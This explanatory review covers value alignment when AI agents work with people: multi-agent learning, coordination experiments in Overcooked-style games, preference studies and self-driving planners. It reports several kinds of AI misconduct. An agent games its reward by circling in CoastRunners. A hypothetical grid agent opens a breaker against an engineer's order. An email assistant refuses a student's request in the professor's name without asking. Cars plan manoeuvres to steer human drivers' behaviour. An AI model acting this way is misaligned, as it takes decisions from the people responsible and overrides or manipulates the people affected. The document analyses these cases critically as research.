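# Value alignment when AI systems cooperate with people

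## What changes when an AI system's teammates are people?

Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with what people value. Most research on it considers one machine and one person, as McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues found in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026), a review of 172 papers. Many learned systems work in more crowded settings, such as self-driving cars among human drivers and pedestrians, software that helps engineers run a power grid, and computer players that join human teams. The people in these settings have wishes that designers did not write into the software, and designers cannot retrain them to want something else.

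### How a team of machines learns

An agent is a learned software system that chooses actions, and its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, works by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase total reward over the long run. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how the reward is set. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It got a high score by going round in circles and never finished the race.

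In a cooperative multi-agent system, several agents learn to earn one reward together. The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024) sets out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Take two robots carrying a table through a house. The world is in some state s (where the robots, the table and the furniture are), and neither robot sees all of it. At each step both robots choose an action at the same moment, each going only by its own history of observations and actions. The pair of actions, a, moves the world to a new state with some probability, each robot gets a new observation, and the team receives a single number R(s, a). A joint policy is a pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, and its value V is the total reward that it earns on average, often with later rewards counting for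 less. To solve the problem is to

maximise V(π₁, π₂) over both π₁ and π₂.

This line contains two assumptions. First, both robots share one R, so neither has a separate objective, and whoever writes R sets the objective for the whole team. Second, the maximisation runs over both policies, so the designer may change either robot to suit the other. Amato describes the most common training scheme, centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm can use everything available, including the other agents' policies and the true state. Each agent later runs on its own observations. Agents can also learn separately, with no joint phase, but they all still learn to maximise the same R.

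Even with this much control, the problem is large. By Amato's formula, a robot with two actions and two possible observations per step has 2³¹ deterministic policies over five steps, about 2.1 billion, and a pair of robots has the square of that. Practical methods sample instead of searching exhaustively, but sampling requires a great many practice runs, which robots can complete in a simulator and people mostly can't.

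### What a person brings to the team

When a person replaces one robot in a team, the problem becomes maximising V(π_A, π_H) over π_A alone, where π_A is the agent's policy and π_H is the person's behaviour. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this model. It extends the Dec-POMDP with a human policy that the agent cannot access, a set of human goals, and a separate human reward, which is a numerical proxy for how far the person achieves those goals. The team metric is the number designers use to train or judge the system, such as points, traffic flow or hours without a blackout. When the team metric rises, the human reward can rise or fall.

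In many settings the agent has no direct reading of the human reward. Asking for it only goes so far, because people are poor at putting their preferences into explicit statements and find it hard to express values outside concrete examples, according to the literature that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed. Watching people is ambiguous too. A driver who lets the car take over at every roundabout may be content, or tired, or unaware that there was a choice. (One proposal, the assistance game, has the agent work for a reward that only the person knows and learn about it along the way.)

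People also adapt in ways the designer doesn't control. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) covers the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with strangers without prior coordination. The agent can influence what its teammates do, but it can't change their policies, and they may be learning at the same time. Joint training with people is often impossible, and the survey reports that agents trained jointly to a high team score often do poorly with new teammates. Gao and colleagues include a person in their model, but they keep the human policy fixed while the agent learns, which is convenient but somewhat unrealistic. Pedestrians who discover that a certain kind of car always stops may start stepping out earlier, and the car then has to deal with behavior that differs from its training data.

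Ad hoc teamwork still assumes that a teammate's private aims do not conflict with the common task. This assumption can fail in ordinary ways when the teammates are people. For example, a grid engineer may want to do some of the switching by hand to stay in practice, even when the agent is faster.

People can also be injured. A Dec-POMDP represents a collision as a negative reward, which a large enough gain elsewhere cancels. Many people would refuse that trade if the collision were with a pedestrian. Gabriel describes rights as claims by individuals that resist this kind of adding up, and he thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that an agent that learns by optimisation will respect them.

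Finally, a person may have authority over the agent. A police officer can order a car to stop, and an engineer can refuse a switching action. The Dec-POMDP does not represent authority, so the agent treats an order as another observation, which matters only through its effect on expected reward. Designers can give orders more weight, but strict obedience can lead to worse results. McKinlay and colleagues cite 2017 work by Milli and co-authors in which people gave imperfect orders, and agents that tried to serve the underlying preferences performed better. McKinlay and colleagues still want careful ethical consideration before any agent overrides a person, and they note that the agent would first have to identify the person's values correctly.

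### What "aligned" means in a mixed team

Researchers do not agree on a definition of values, and many don't offer one. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, cite the review as finding that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values and 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample was built from four much-cited papers, three of them about language models or assistants, so it may not represent research on robots or cars.

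*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the preference-based view, which holds that an agent serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and that an agent serving several people should do the same for their aggregate preferences. McKinlay and colleagues distinguish values, goals and preferences, which this view conflates. Values are general and abstract, such as safety. Goals apply values to a particular situation, such as getting the children to school without an accident. Preferences rank the available options, for example by putting the slow road above the motorway. An agent that records only the choice of the slow road cannot tell whether the driver cares about safety, fuel or the view, so it will guess badly when those concerns favour different roads.

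Experimenters tend to use a narrower definition of value alignment. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) define it as the degree to which robot and person share goals within a task, as those goals shift. They ask whether matching the person's values always helps the team, as earlier work had assumed. Their results suggest that the benefit depends on what the robot knows at the start. Adapting to the individual in real time improved trust, and people's own impression of performance, when the robot started without a good estimate of that person's values. A related study, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), gives the person and the robot separate reward functions and treats neither as the true one.

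Whether a behaviour counts as aligned depends on the definition of alignment. Gabriel distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices suggest they want), ideal preferences, interests and values. A car that takes over at every roundabout matches its driver's revealed preferences, but it may be working against her interests if she is slowly forgetting how to drive.

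McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous systems that must express abstract values in varied contexts and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. A more specific definition for a mixed team is that an agent is aligned to the degree that its actions, over the whole of the work, serve what the affected people value and leave them the decisions that are properly theirs. The condition about decisions is needed because an agent can give people good results and still make decisions that should have been theirs.

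### Three different failures

An AI agent can wrongly predict what people will do. Every agent that works near people relies on a human model, which is an assumption about how people act, even if it only assumes that they act like its training partners. For example, a self-driving car might pull into a gap because its model predicts that the driver behind will brake, but he accelerates instead. Better data or more caution would help avoid such mistakes.

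An agent can also predict people very well but pursue a team metric that differs from what they want. In a toy example from Gao and colleagues, an agent and a person stand on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move, and the team's task is to get a coin. The agent can push the obstacle towards the person, walk through and take the coin, or pull it the other way and let the person take the coin. Both options complete the task, so the task reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the one in which the person gets to do something. More data about people does not fix this and might make it worse, since an agent with an accurate model of a slow partner can work around that partner more efficiently. Experiments with cooperative games have looked at how far team scores differ from people's preferences in practice.

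McKinlay and colleagues observe that an autonomous agent is almost certainly a proxy for some other person or group. When a delivery robot hurries a warehouse worker, for example, the conflict is between the worker and whoever chose to measure the robot by deliveries per hour.

In the remaining failure, the agent takes control that should belong to a person. Suppose a grid agent opens a breaker that the engineer told it to leave closed, and this prevents an overload. The agent's prediction was right and the result was good for everyone, but the engineer is responsible for the grid and has lost the power to decide what happens on it.

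An AI system can misjudge what its user wants and also fail to check before acting. Hegemann and colleagues imagine a digital assistant that handles a professor's mail. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, and the assistant politely refuses in the professor's name without asking, because the professor has refused such requests before. This time the professor would have said yes. Hegemann and colleagues argue that measures of trust and teamwork can miss such problems, since people may trust an agent and work well with it while it pursues outcomes they would not endorse. They propose a 13-item questionnaire instead, in which users rate whether a system seems to understand what matters to them and whether its actions reflect it. These ratings are perceptions, which can be mistaken, and they concern only the user's own values, so effects on other people need a separate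 check.

### Partner, user, bystander, operator

The human side of a human-AI team is often several people with different stakes. Four roles cover most cases in driving and power-grid operation.

| Role | On the road | On the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner: acts together with the agent on a task | A driver who shares the steering with a driver-assistance agent | A line worker who switches equipment by hand while the agent reroutes current |
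| User: the person the agent is there to serve | A robotaxi passenger | A factory manager who pays for a steady supply |
| Bystander: feels the effects without being the user | A cyclist in the next lane | A resident beside a backup plant that the agent starts up |
| Operator: a trained person responsible for the system | A remote supervisor of a robotaxi fleet | A control-room engineer |

One person can hold two roles, as when the control-room engineer becomes a partner by working through a fault with the agent. The roles matter because they give people different ways to protect themselves. A passenger who dislikes the driving can take another taxi and an operator can step in, but the cyclist never agreed to take part and may have no way to object in time.

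*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of others. For example, a passenger late for a train may want a self-driving car to squeeze through small gaps, which puts a cyclist at risk. McKinlay and colleagues found that research on stakeholders concentrates on developers and users, so people like the cyclist get less attention.

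### Taking over or sharing: an illustrative example

These numbers are made up for illustration. An agent and its partner have a job to do, and the agent can either take it over or share the work.

| | Team metric | Human reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes over | 10 | 2 |
| Agent shares | 9 | 8 |

An agent that maximises the team metric takes over because doing so raises the team's score from 9 to 10, even though the partner loses six points of human reward. This can happen without any bug or misprediction.

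Suppose the designer adds the human reward to the objective with a weight w. Taking over is then worth 10 + 2w and sharing is worth 9 + 8w, so the agent shares when w > 1/6. At w = 0.1 it still takes over (10.2 against 9.8), and at w = 0.5 it shares (13 against 11). In general, the threshold is the team points lost divided by the human points gained. Gao and colleagues start from an objective of the same form, expected task reward plus a weight times expected human reward. They warn that simply adding the two can reward the agent for what the person achieved unaided, which teaches it the wrong behaviour.

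The threshold is accurate only if the values in the table are. Suppose the designer cannot observe the human reward and uses minutes saved as a proxy, which values sharing at 2.5 instead of 8. The threshold then rises from 1/6 to 2, so even with w = 1 the agent takes over, because taking over scores 12 and sharing scores 11.5. If the proxy is fine but the human model underrates the partner's skill and predicts a team score of 5 for sharing, the threshold is 5/6, and w = 0.5 is no longer enough to make the agent share. The table also leaves out effects on bystanders unless someone adds a column for them.

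Authority does not fit into the sum in the same way. If the partner says "leave this to me" and the agent treats the remark as evidence about human reward, the agent may still take over when the weight is low. If the partner has a real right to refuse, the refusal removes the top row from the table. The agent then shares even at a weight of zero, and the team scores one point less.

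## Does a high team score make an agent a good partner for people?

Designers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The resulting score is V(π_A, π_A), since every copy follows the agent's own policy. With a person on the team, the score becomes V(π_A, π_H), and self-play does nothing to keep the two scores close. An agent can therefore look excellent in simulation and still be a poor teammate for people. Researchers have made good progress on coordination with people since 2019, but experiments with human players have also found that people sometimes reject the agent that earns their team the most points, a problem that better coordination doesn't remove.

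### Why self-play scores do not carry over

Two cooks share a kitchen with a counter in the middle and a corridor around it that is too narrow for them to pass each other. They earn 1 point if both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and 0 if they choose different directions and block each other. In self-play, the agent and its copy settle on one direction, depending on accidents early in training, and earn 1 point every time. With a person who walks the other way, the same agent earns 0. The agent has learned a convention that works with its copies but that nobody else has any reason to follow.

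Agents trained by self-play cope much better with strangers in competitive games than in cooperative ones. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. A player who picks each side with equal probability averages zero whatever the opponent does. Every finite two-player zero-sum game (one in which one player's gain is the other's loss) has a policy like this, called the minimax policy, which secures the best average result a player can guarantee against any opponent. Self-play in such games should move towards the minimax policy, so a human opponent with an unfamiliar style can't push the agent's average below the guaranteed level.

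The kitchen also has a safe policy, which is to pick a direction at random. A cook who does this averages half a point with any partner, including another cook who does the same. Self-play maximizes the score among copies, so it moves away from this policy and towards a convention that scores higher. The resulting agent scores well with its copies but has no guaranteed score with anyone else.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured how much private conventions can lower agents' scores with unfamiliar partners. In one of their tasks, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different goals. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, and any of them works if everyone follows it. If two teams each chose one at random, they would agree only once in 24 times. Agents trained by ordinary self-play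 scored 990 with their copies but 77 in cross-play, which pairs an agent with partners from separate runs of the same training method.

Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues had shown the problem with human players in 2019, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. Self-play agents coordinated very well with themselves but poorly with people, whose way of playing they had never met in training. An agent trained alongside a model that imitated recorded human play did significantly better with people. It learned to use both pots and could either lead or follow. A weakness of the human model was that it did not adapt, whereas real players learn what to expect from their partner during the game.

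### Practising with many kinds of partner

Recordings of human play are expensive, so most later work has tried to prepare agents for people without using recordings, mainly by varying the agents' practice partners. Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, trains several agents separately and saves versions of them from different stages of training, so that some are clumsy and some skilled. It then trains a new agent to work with all of them. GAMMA, a later method, fits a generative model to the behaviour of such a population and uses it to generate more partners.

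Kang and colleagues took another route. Their method picks a situation in the game and penalises the practice partner for getting close to it, so that the partner has to find a different way of doing the job. The agent then trains with these partners as well as with its own copies. If blocking a situation would make the task nearly impossible (the place where a cook picks up plates, for instance), the method learns to pick that situation less often. Scores on four Overcooked kitchens show how misleading a self-play score can be:

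| Kitchen | Self-play agent with its copy | Self-play agent in cross-play | Kang and colleagues' agent with its copy | Kang and colleagues' agent in cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |

In Forced Coordination, the ordinary self-play agent scores 200 in self-play and the agent with more varied training scores 193. A developer who compared them by these scores would choose the ordinary agent, which scores 10 with unfamiliar partners. The more varied training also had an advantage with people. When 40 participants played one-minute rounds without knowing which method had produced their partner, Kang and colleagues found that their agent had the highest scores in all five kitchens they tested, the fewest collisions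 per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth coordination.

Varied practice makes an agent robust, but it may still treat every partner much alike. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an agent that identifies its partner's type and adapts its play to suit. Using recordings of artificial agents playing together, they trained a network to compress each player's behaviour into a few numbers and predict the player's next moves from them. They then grouped these summaries into types and trained the agent to play well with each type.

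During a game the agent keeps a weight for each type, and all the weights start out equal. Each type implies a prediction of the partner's next move. When the partner moves, the agent raises the weight of the types that predicted the move well and lowers the others. In the simplest case it multiplies each weight by the probability that the type had given to the actual move, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Finally it applies a step called fixed share, which takes a small fraction α of all the weight and spreads it equally over the K types:

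new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/K.

The agent plays whatever suits the type with the largest weight.

The sharing step matters because people change their minds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person has played like type A for some time and now switches to type B, and each new move is four times as likely under B as under A. Without sharing, B's weight might have shrunk to one in a million, and it would take ten moves to overtake A's. With α = 0.05, B's weight never falls below 0.025, and it overtakes A's in three moves. Li and colleagues tested this by swapping the agent's artificial partner halfway through a game. A version without sharing failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

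They then recruited 119 people online for a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. Each participant played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with a different agent each time: the adaptive agent, a GAMMA agent, and a simpler agent trained directly against a population of partners. The agents can take ten actions a second and people only three or four, so the researchers slowed the agents to human speed. Teams with the adaptive agent scored significantly more than teams with either of the others. Li and colleagues report that participants rated the adaptive agent significantly higher on trust and team fluency only in comparison with the simpler agent, so the extra points over GAMMA did not clearly make people like their partner more.

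Score and preference matched much more closely in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The study used a burrito kitchen in which each player sees only the area around their own character. Because the partner is often out of sight, the study's agent learns to estimate the partner's location and probable next action. Sixty-six participants played a two-minute round with each of three agents (this one, GAMMA and GOAT), in random order and without knowing which was which, and then ranked them.

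| Agent | Mean score with people | Ranked first by | Overall rating (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues' agent | 476.0 | 48 of 66 | 5.27 |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 of 66 | 3.45 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 of 66 | 3.18 |

Participants clearly preferred the best-scoring agent, and also rated it the most predictable and adaptable. This is probably because all three agents were trying to do the same thing, with different success. A cook who misjudges where you are going gets in your way, which loses points and is annoying, so better prediction helps with both. Of the other two agents, GOAT earned a few more points than GAMMA but got lower ratings in all six survey categories. The difference is small, and Yang and colleagues did not test it, so it may be chance.

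### When people prefer the weaker teammate

Earlier work had already suggested that team scores and people's preferences can diverge. In 2021 Ho Chit Siu and colleagues compared learned and rule-based agents as partners for people in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have different information about the cards and use their moves partly to communicate. People preferred the rule-based agents, which Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, attribute to those agents being more predictable and easier to play with. Kevin McKee, Xuechunzi Bai and Susan Fiske (2024) studied how people perceive the warmth and competence of artificial partners. Mayer and colleagues list both traits, along with intentionality and fun, among those that contribute to successful collaboration. A team score can reflect a partner's competence, but it doesn't obviously measure whether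 the partner seems considerate.

Mayer and colleagues tried to vary consideration directly. In their game, a person and an AI agent each steer a small square in a circular arena. Targets worth up to 15 points drift across in straight lines and vanish at the edge. When the person clicks on a target, the square heads for the best point to intercept it, so the skill lies in choosing targets rather than steering. Each target can be caught once, by either player, and the stated aim is the highest possible team score. A marker shows which target each player is pursuing. At most 5 targets are present at a time in one condition, and at most 15 in the other.

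All five agents in the experiment share the same planning method. It considers every sequence of up to three catches, picks the one worth the most points (with a discount for later catches), and switches only when a new plan is at least 20% better. The agents differ in how they take the person into account:

| Agent | How it treats the person | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
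| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorant | Plans as if the person had no intentions | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone the targets that the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also keeps to the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before each new target for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

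The analysis covers 287 people recruited online in the United States. Each person played with two of the five agents. They played two three-minute rounds with each agent, one with few targets and one with many. The agents changed name and colour between the two conditions, so participants had reason to think they were playing with four different bots. After each pair of rounds, they rated both agents on eight questions and then had to choose which one they preferred to play with. The percentages in the table show how often participants chose each agent across all its pairings.

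With few targets, the Ignorant agent produced the highest team score, followed closely by Omit. But the person's own score was lowest with Ignorant, and participants chose that agent in only 20% of its pairings. They rated it as competent as Divide and Delay in this condition, but worse than all the others for being part of a team, being easy to play with and being fun. Many wrote that it was a poor teammate. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly but not significantly higher than Ignorant's, and people still rejected Ignorant.

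To find out what drove the choices, Mayer and colleagues fitted a model in which the odds of choosing agent X over agent Y depend on the differences between them:

log [P(choose X) / P(choose Y)] = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

Here X₁, X₂ and so on are measurements from the rounds with agent X, such as the person's score, the agent's score, the gap between the two, and the number of "steals" (targets the person marked first but the agent caught). Each β is the weight of one measurement. The researchers report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without a given effect. Values above 3 count as moderate evidence for the effect and values above 10 as strong evidence.

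A larger gap between the players' scores made people less likely to choose an agent, with a Bayes factor of 7 with few targets and 272 with many. Falling behind the agent put people off more than being ahead of it. Steals made people much less likely to choose an agent when targets were few (a Bayes factor of about 8,100), but had no clear effect when targets were plentiful. Neither the person's score nor the agent's score usefully predicted the choice.

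Mayer and colleagues' conclusion that performance did not drive preferences is a little too strong for their data. The Bayes factors for the raw scores lie between about 0.8 and 1.4, and a value near 1 means that the data hardly favour either answer. The measurements also overlap, because whenever the agent is ahead, the gap is its score minus the person's. The model therefore can't fully separate an aversion to inequality from a wish to score more oneself. All the game measurements together predicted only 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The survey ratings predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many, but participants gave those ratings just before choosing, so the ratings and choices are close to being answers to the same question.

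The direct comparisons between agents are also evidence against the idea that people simply prefer a partner whose score is close to their own. Delay is Omit with a handicap, which the designers added to narrow the gap between agent and person. With few targets, participants scored highest with Delay, yet 77% of those who compared it with Omit preferred Omit. That figure is imprecise, because only about 29 people compared each pair of agents if the assignment was even, but people evidently didn't want their partner to slow down for their sake. Bottom-Feeder, which leaves the valuable targets to the person, had a similar problem when there were more targets. Its behaviour made sense with five targets to share, and 67% chose it. With fifteen, the same behaviour wasted the agent's time, participants rated it the least competent of the five agents, and its share fell to 44%. People seem to want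 a capable partner that doesn't get in their way.

### How the total can rise while the person's part shrinks

The team score in this game is the sum T = A + H, where A is what the agent catches and H is what the person catches. A change in the agent's behaviour raises T whenever A gains more than H loses. T doesn't depend on how the catch is split, so a round of 50 and 50 scores the same as one of 90 and 10.

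The rules make it easy for the agent to gain at the person's expense. A new target appears only when an old one reaches the edge, or would have reached it if nobody had caught it, so neither player can bring more points into the game by playing faster. Any target the agent catches is also one the person can't. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the person is heading for a target worth 12 and the agent is nearer to it. If the agent leaves it for the person and catches a target worth 4 elsewhere, the team scores 16. If the agent has time to catch both, and the person turns round and catches one worth 3, the team scores 19, but the person scores 3 instead of 12.

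With fifteen targets in the arena, the agent usually has another good one nearby, so it loses little by leaving the person's target alone. This would explain why Omit performed about as well as Ignorant when targets were plentiful and slightly worse when they were scarce. How much the agent loses by being considerate depends on how often it and the person compete for the same thing.

The Ignorant agent does this without any model of the person. If, like Omit, it knew which target the person was after but still maximised T, it could use that knowledge to work out which steals would raise T. Another remedy is to change the objective, as Gao and colleagues did when they added human goals to an agent's reward in the online battle game Honor of Kings.

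The size of the trade-off is encouraging, at least in this game. Of the participants who compared Omit with Ignorant, 82% preferred Omit when targets were few and 71% when there were many. Omit lowered the team's score slightly when targets were few and not measurably when there were many. Mayer and colleagues made the change by removing a few targets from the list that the planner considers, which suggests that designers could make existing systems more considerate with little effort. However, their agents followed fixed rules, and they did not test whether the same method works for learned agents.

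### Giving people control over their partner

A designer can also let people decide how their partner should behave. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked agent that received the normal reward for each delivered dish, plus extra rewards for putting onions in the pot, for plating soup and for being the one to deliver the dish. Each extra reward had a weight, which was drawn at random at the start of every practice game and which the agent could observe. A negative weight turned the reward into a penalty. The agent learned a single policy that could play in many styles, and a person could select a style by setting each weight to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage").

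In their first experiment, the controls were hidden and every weight was set to zero. Fifty-nine people compared this agent with an ordinary self-play agent in 45-second rounds. Teams with the adjustable agent delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchens, and participants preferred it in the same four, so preference matched score, as in Yang and colleagues' study. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook does all the jobs that the settings affect, so changing the settings added little useful variety to the agent's training.

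The second experiment separated the two. Its 116 participants earned a bonus for every dish, and each played with three versions of the adjustable agent. With the controllable version, participants chose the settings before each round. The fixed version had random settings they could see but not change, and the hidden version had random settings they could not see. After each round, participants rated the partner on a 21-step scale.

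McDonald and Gonzalez estimated the effect of control with the score held constant. People rated the controllable partner 1.55 steps more effective and 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the hidden version. One additional point of score (one dish, if the score is counted as in the first experiment) raised effectiveness by 1.25 steps and enjoyment by 1.23, slightly less than control did. Letting people see the settings but not change them made the partner seem more predictable but had no significant effect on how effective or enjoyable they found it.

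Control also raised expectations. Participants rated partners lower when they seemed to depart from their settings, especially when the participants had chosen those settings themselves. In the final round on each kitchen, participants could play with any version, and they chose the controllable one most often.

People did not always use the controls to score as much as possible. In three of the five kitchens they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people value a predictable partner above points. But participants may not have known which settings scored best, since they had only a few rounds to try them. The ratings are firmer evidence because that comparison adjusts for the score.

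### Should performance come first?

One objection is that liking a partner is different from benefiting from it. A driver may hate his car's automatic brake even though it has saved his life. Where mistakes can injure people or cut off a city's electricity, designers should arguably maximise performance and accept that some users will be unhappy.

Some of the evidence above supports the objection. In McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, people judged a partner more *effective* when they controlled it, even at the same score. If ratings can rise while results stay the same, they are an unreliable guide to how well a system works. The experiments also used games in which the worst outcome was a lost bonus, and people might choose differently if their safety depended on the score. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people might be included in a team to satisfy their preferences, particularly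 in low-stakes settings, even when machines alone would get better results.

Designers may often be able to get both performance and consideration, though the objection assumes they have to choose. Omit performed about as well as Ignorant, and in the studies by Kang, Li and Yang and their colleagues, better coordination raised both scores and ratings. Where an agent can be considerate without performing worse, a designer who puts performance first has no reason to prefer an inconsiderate one. The hard cases are those like the arena with few targets, where being considerate does lower performance somewhat.

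The best reply for those cases is that a system's measured performance matters only while people use it as intended. If operators dislike a system, they may switch it off or work around it. Mayer and colleagues argue that adoption will depend critically on whether people accept these agents, but they did not test this. Their participants stated a preference and never had to live with it. The closest test is the last round of McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, in which people played for money with the partner they had chosen. It shows that people will turn down a partner after a few minutes if they can, but not what they do over months at work, where an employer has usually chosen the system and working around it may be the only option left. None of the experiments let people work around a system.

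The reply also points out that people can lose skill. Many safety-critical systems rely on a person to take over when the software fails. If the agent does most of the work, that person gets less practice and may no longer be able to take over. A team score measured before the software fails doesn't include this loss.

How much this matters depends on how bad a failure can be. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team earns 10 points an hour if the agent takes over the work and 9 if it shares it. In a fraction p of hours the agent fails and the person has to manage alone. Someone who has kept in practice then earns 6 points, and someone who has not earns 2. Sharing is better overall when

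9(1 − p) + 6p > 10(1 − p) + 2p,

which means when p is above 0.2. An agent that breaks down in a fifth of all hours would be useless anyway, so on these numbers the performance-first designer wins. Now let a failure be a disaster, which costs 100 points with a practised person in charge and 1,000 with an unpractised one. Sharing is then better whenever p is above 1/901, or roughly one hour in 900. So the argument from skill is strongest in the safety-critical work for which the objection recommends performance first, and a designer who counted failures properly could reach it from performance alone.

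All of this depends on people's skills fading, and these experiments provide evidence only for the first step. Mayer and colleagues showed that people score less when the agent takes no account of them, which probably means they get less useful practice. But their rounds lasted three minutes, and the longest in any of these studies lasted four. To test whether skills fade, researchers would have to measure how well people do alone, let them work beside a dominant or a considerate agent for weeks, and then measure them alone again.

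The objection is right about the automatic brake. The brake acts when no driver could react in time, so the driver loses no useful practice, and his dislike of it is a weak reason to make it brake less. But a control-room engineer must run the grid when the software fails, and how well she does so may depend on how much of the work the agent left to her before the failure.

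## What may a learned driver do to the people around it?

Unlike the people who played the arena game, drivers on a public road never agreed to work with the self-driving car in the next lane, yet they brake, swerve and wait because of what it does. A planner that predicts these reactions can avoid collisions. It can also choose actions to cause particular reactions, and then someone has to decide what a car may make other people do.

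### Planning through other people's reactions

Early planners for self-driving cars mostly treated human drivers as moving obstacles, predicting where each one would go and staying out of its way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, objected that this makes cars defensive and hard to read. This approach also ignores how other drivers respond to what the car does.

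An example of a merge, with made-up numbers, shows the difference. The car can wait or pull in ahead of a driver in the next lane, who can keep her speed or brake.

| | She keeps her speed | She brakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car waits | Car 0, driver 0 | Car 0, driver −2 |
| Car pulls in | Car −100, driver −100 | Car 3, driver −2 |

A planner that expects her to keep her speed whatever happens compares 0 with −100, so the car waits. A planner that models her choice predicts that if the car pulls in, she will brake, because she would rather lose 2 than 100. It then compares 0 with 3, and the car pulls in. The car gains only if she notices the danger and wants to avoid it. If there is a chance p that she isn't looking and doesn't brake, pulling in is worth 3(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only when p is below about 3%.

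*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) sets out the full method, which begins with a model of a human driver. One person drove in a simulator among automated cars. An algorithm then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to search for a reward function R_H that would make this driving close to optimal. R_H depends on simple features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars.

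The planner then considers a short sequence of actions for the car, u_A, and computes the driver's best response:

u_H*(u_A) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_A, u_H).

The planner uses the way the human's response changes with u_A to search for the actions that maximise the car's own reward, R_A(u_A, u_H*(u_A)). The car takes the first step of this plan, and the planner starts again from the new situation.

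This simplifies a game in which both sides reason about each other. Sadigh avoids the full game because it takes too much computation and people don't solve games while doing everyday tasks. Her version assumes that the driver can foresee the car's next few moves and responds to them without trying to influence the car in return. She accepts that it would work badly against an adversary.

The planner improves u_A by following the slope of the car's reward:

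dR_A/du_A = ∂R_A/∂u_A + (∂R_A/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_A).

The term ∂R_A/∂u_A is the direct effect of the car's action on its own reward. The product is the indirect effect, through the driver's response, and a planner that treats her as a moving obstacle in effect sets it to zero. The car uses R_H here only to predict what she will do. Making R_H larger does not increase the car's reward unless R_A includes something she also cares about, such as avoiding a crash.

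This optimisation produced three behaviours. The car merged in front of a human driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes so that they moved to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they went first. The designers did not program these tactics, but in Sadigh's main comparison they did supply the aims. To make the human driver slow down, for example, they added a penalty to the car's reward that grew with the square of the human driver's speed. Sadigh and colleagues also report that the car merges in front of people simply to reach its own goal faster.

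Ten licensed drivers then tried the three situations in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Compared with a car that had no such aim, the influencing car made them drive significantly slower, shifted them left or right as intended, and got them to cross the intersection first significantly more often. They didn't react exactly as predicted, but a crude model learned from one person was still good enough to influence ten others, which suggests that influencing drivers doesn't require understanding them very well. The study was small, and nobody in it could get hurt. It also measured only whether the car had the intended effect on people, not whether the effect was good for them.

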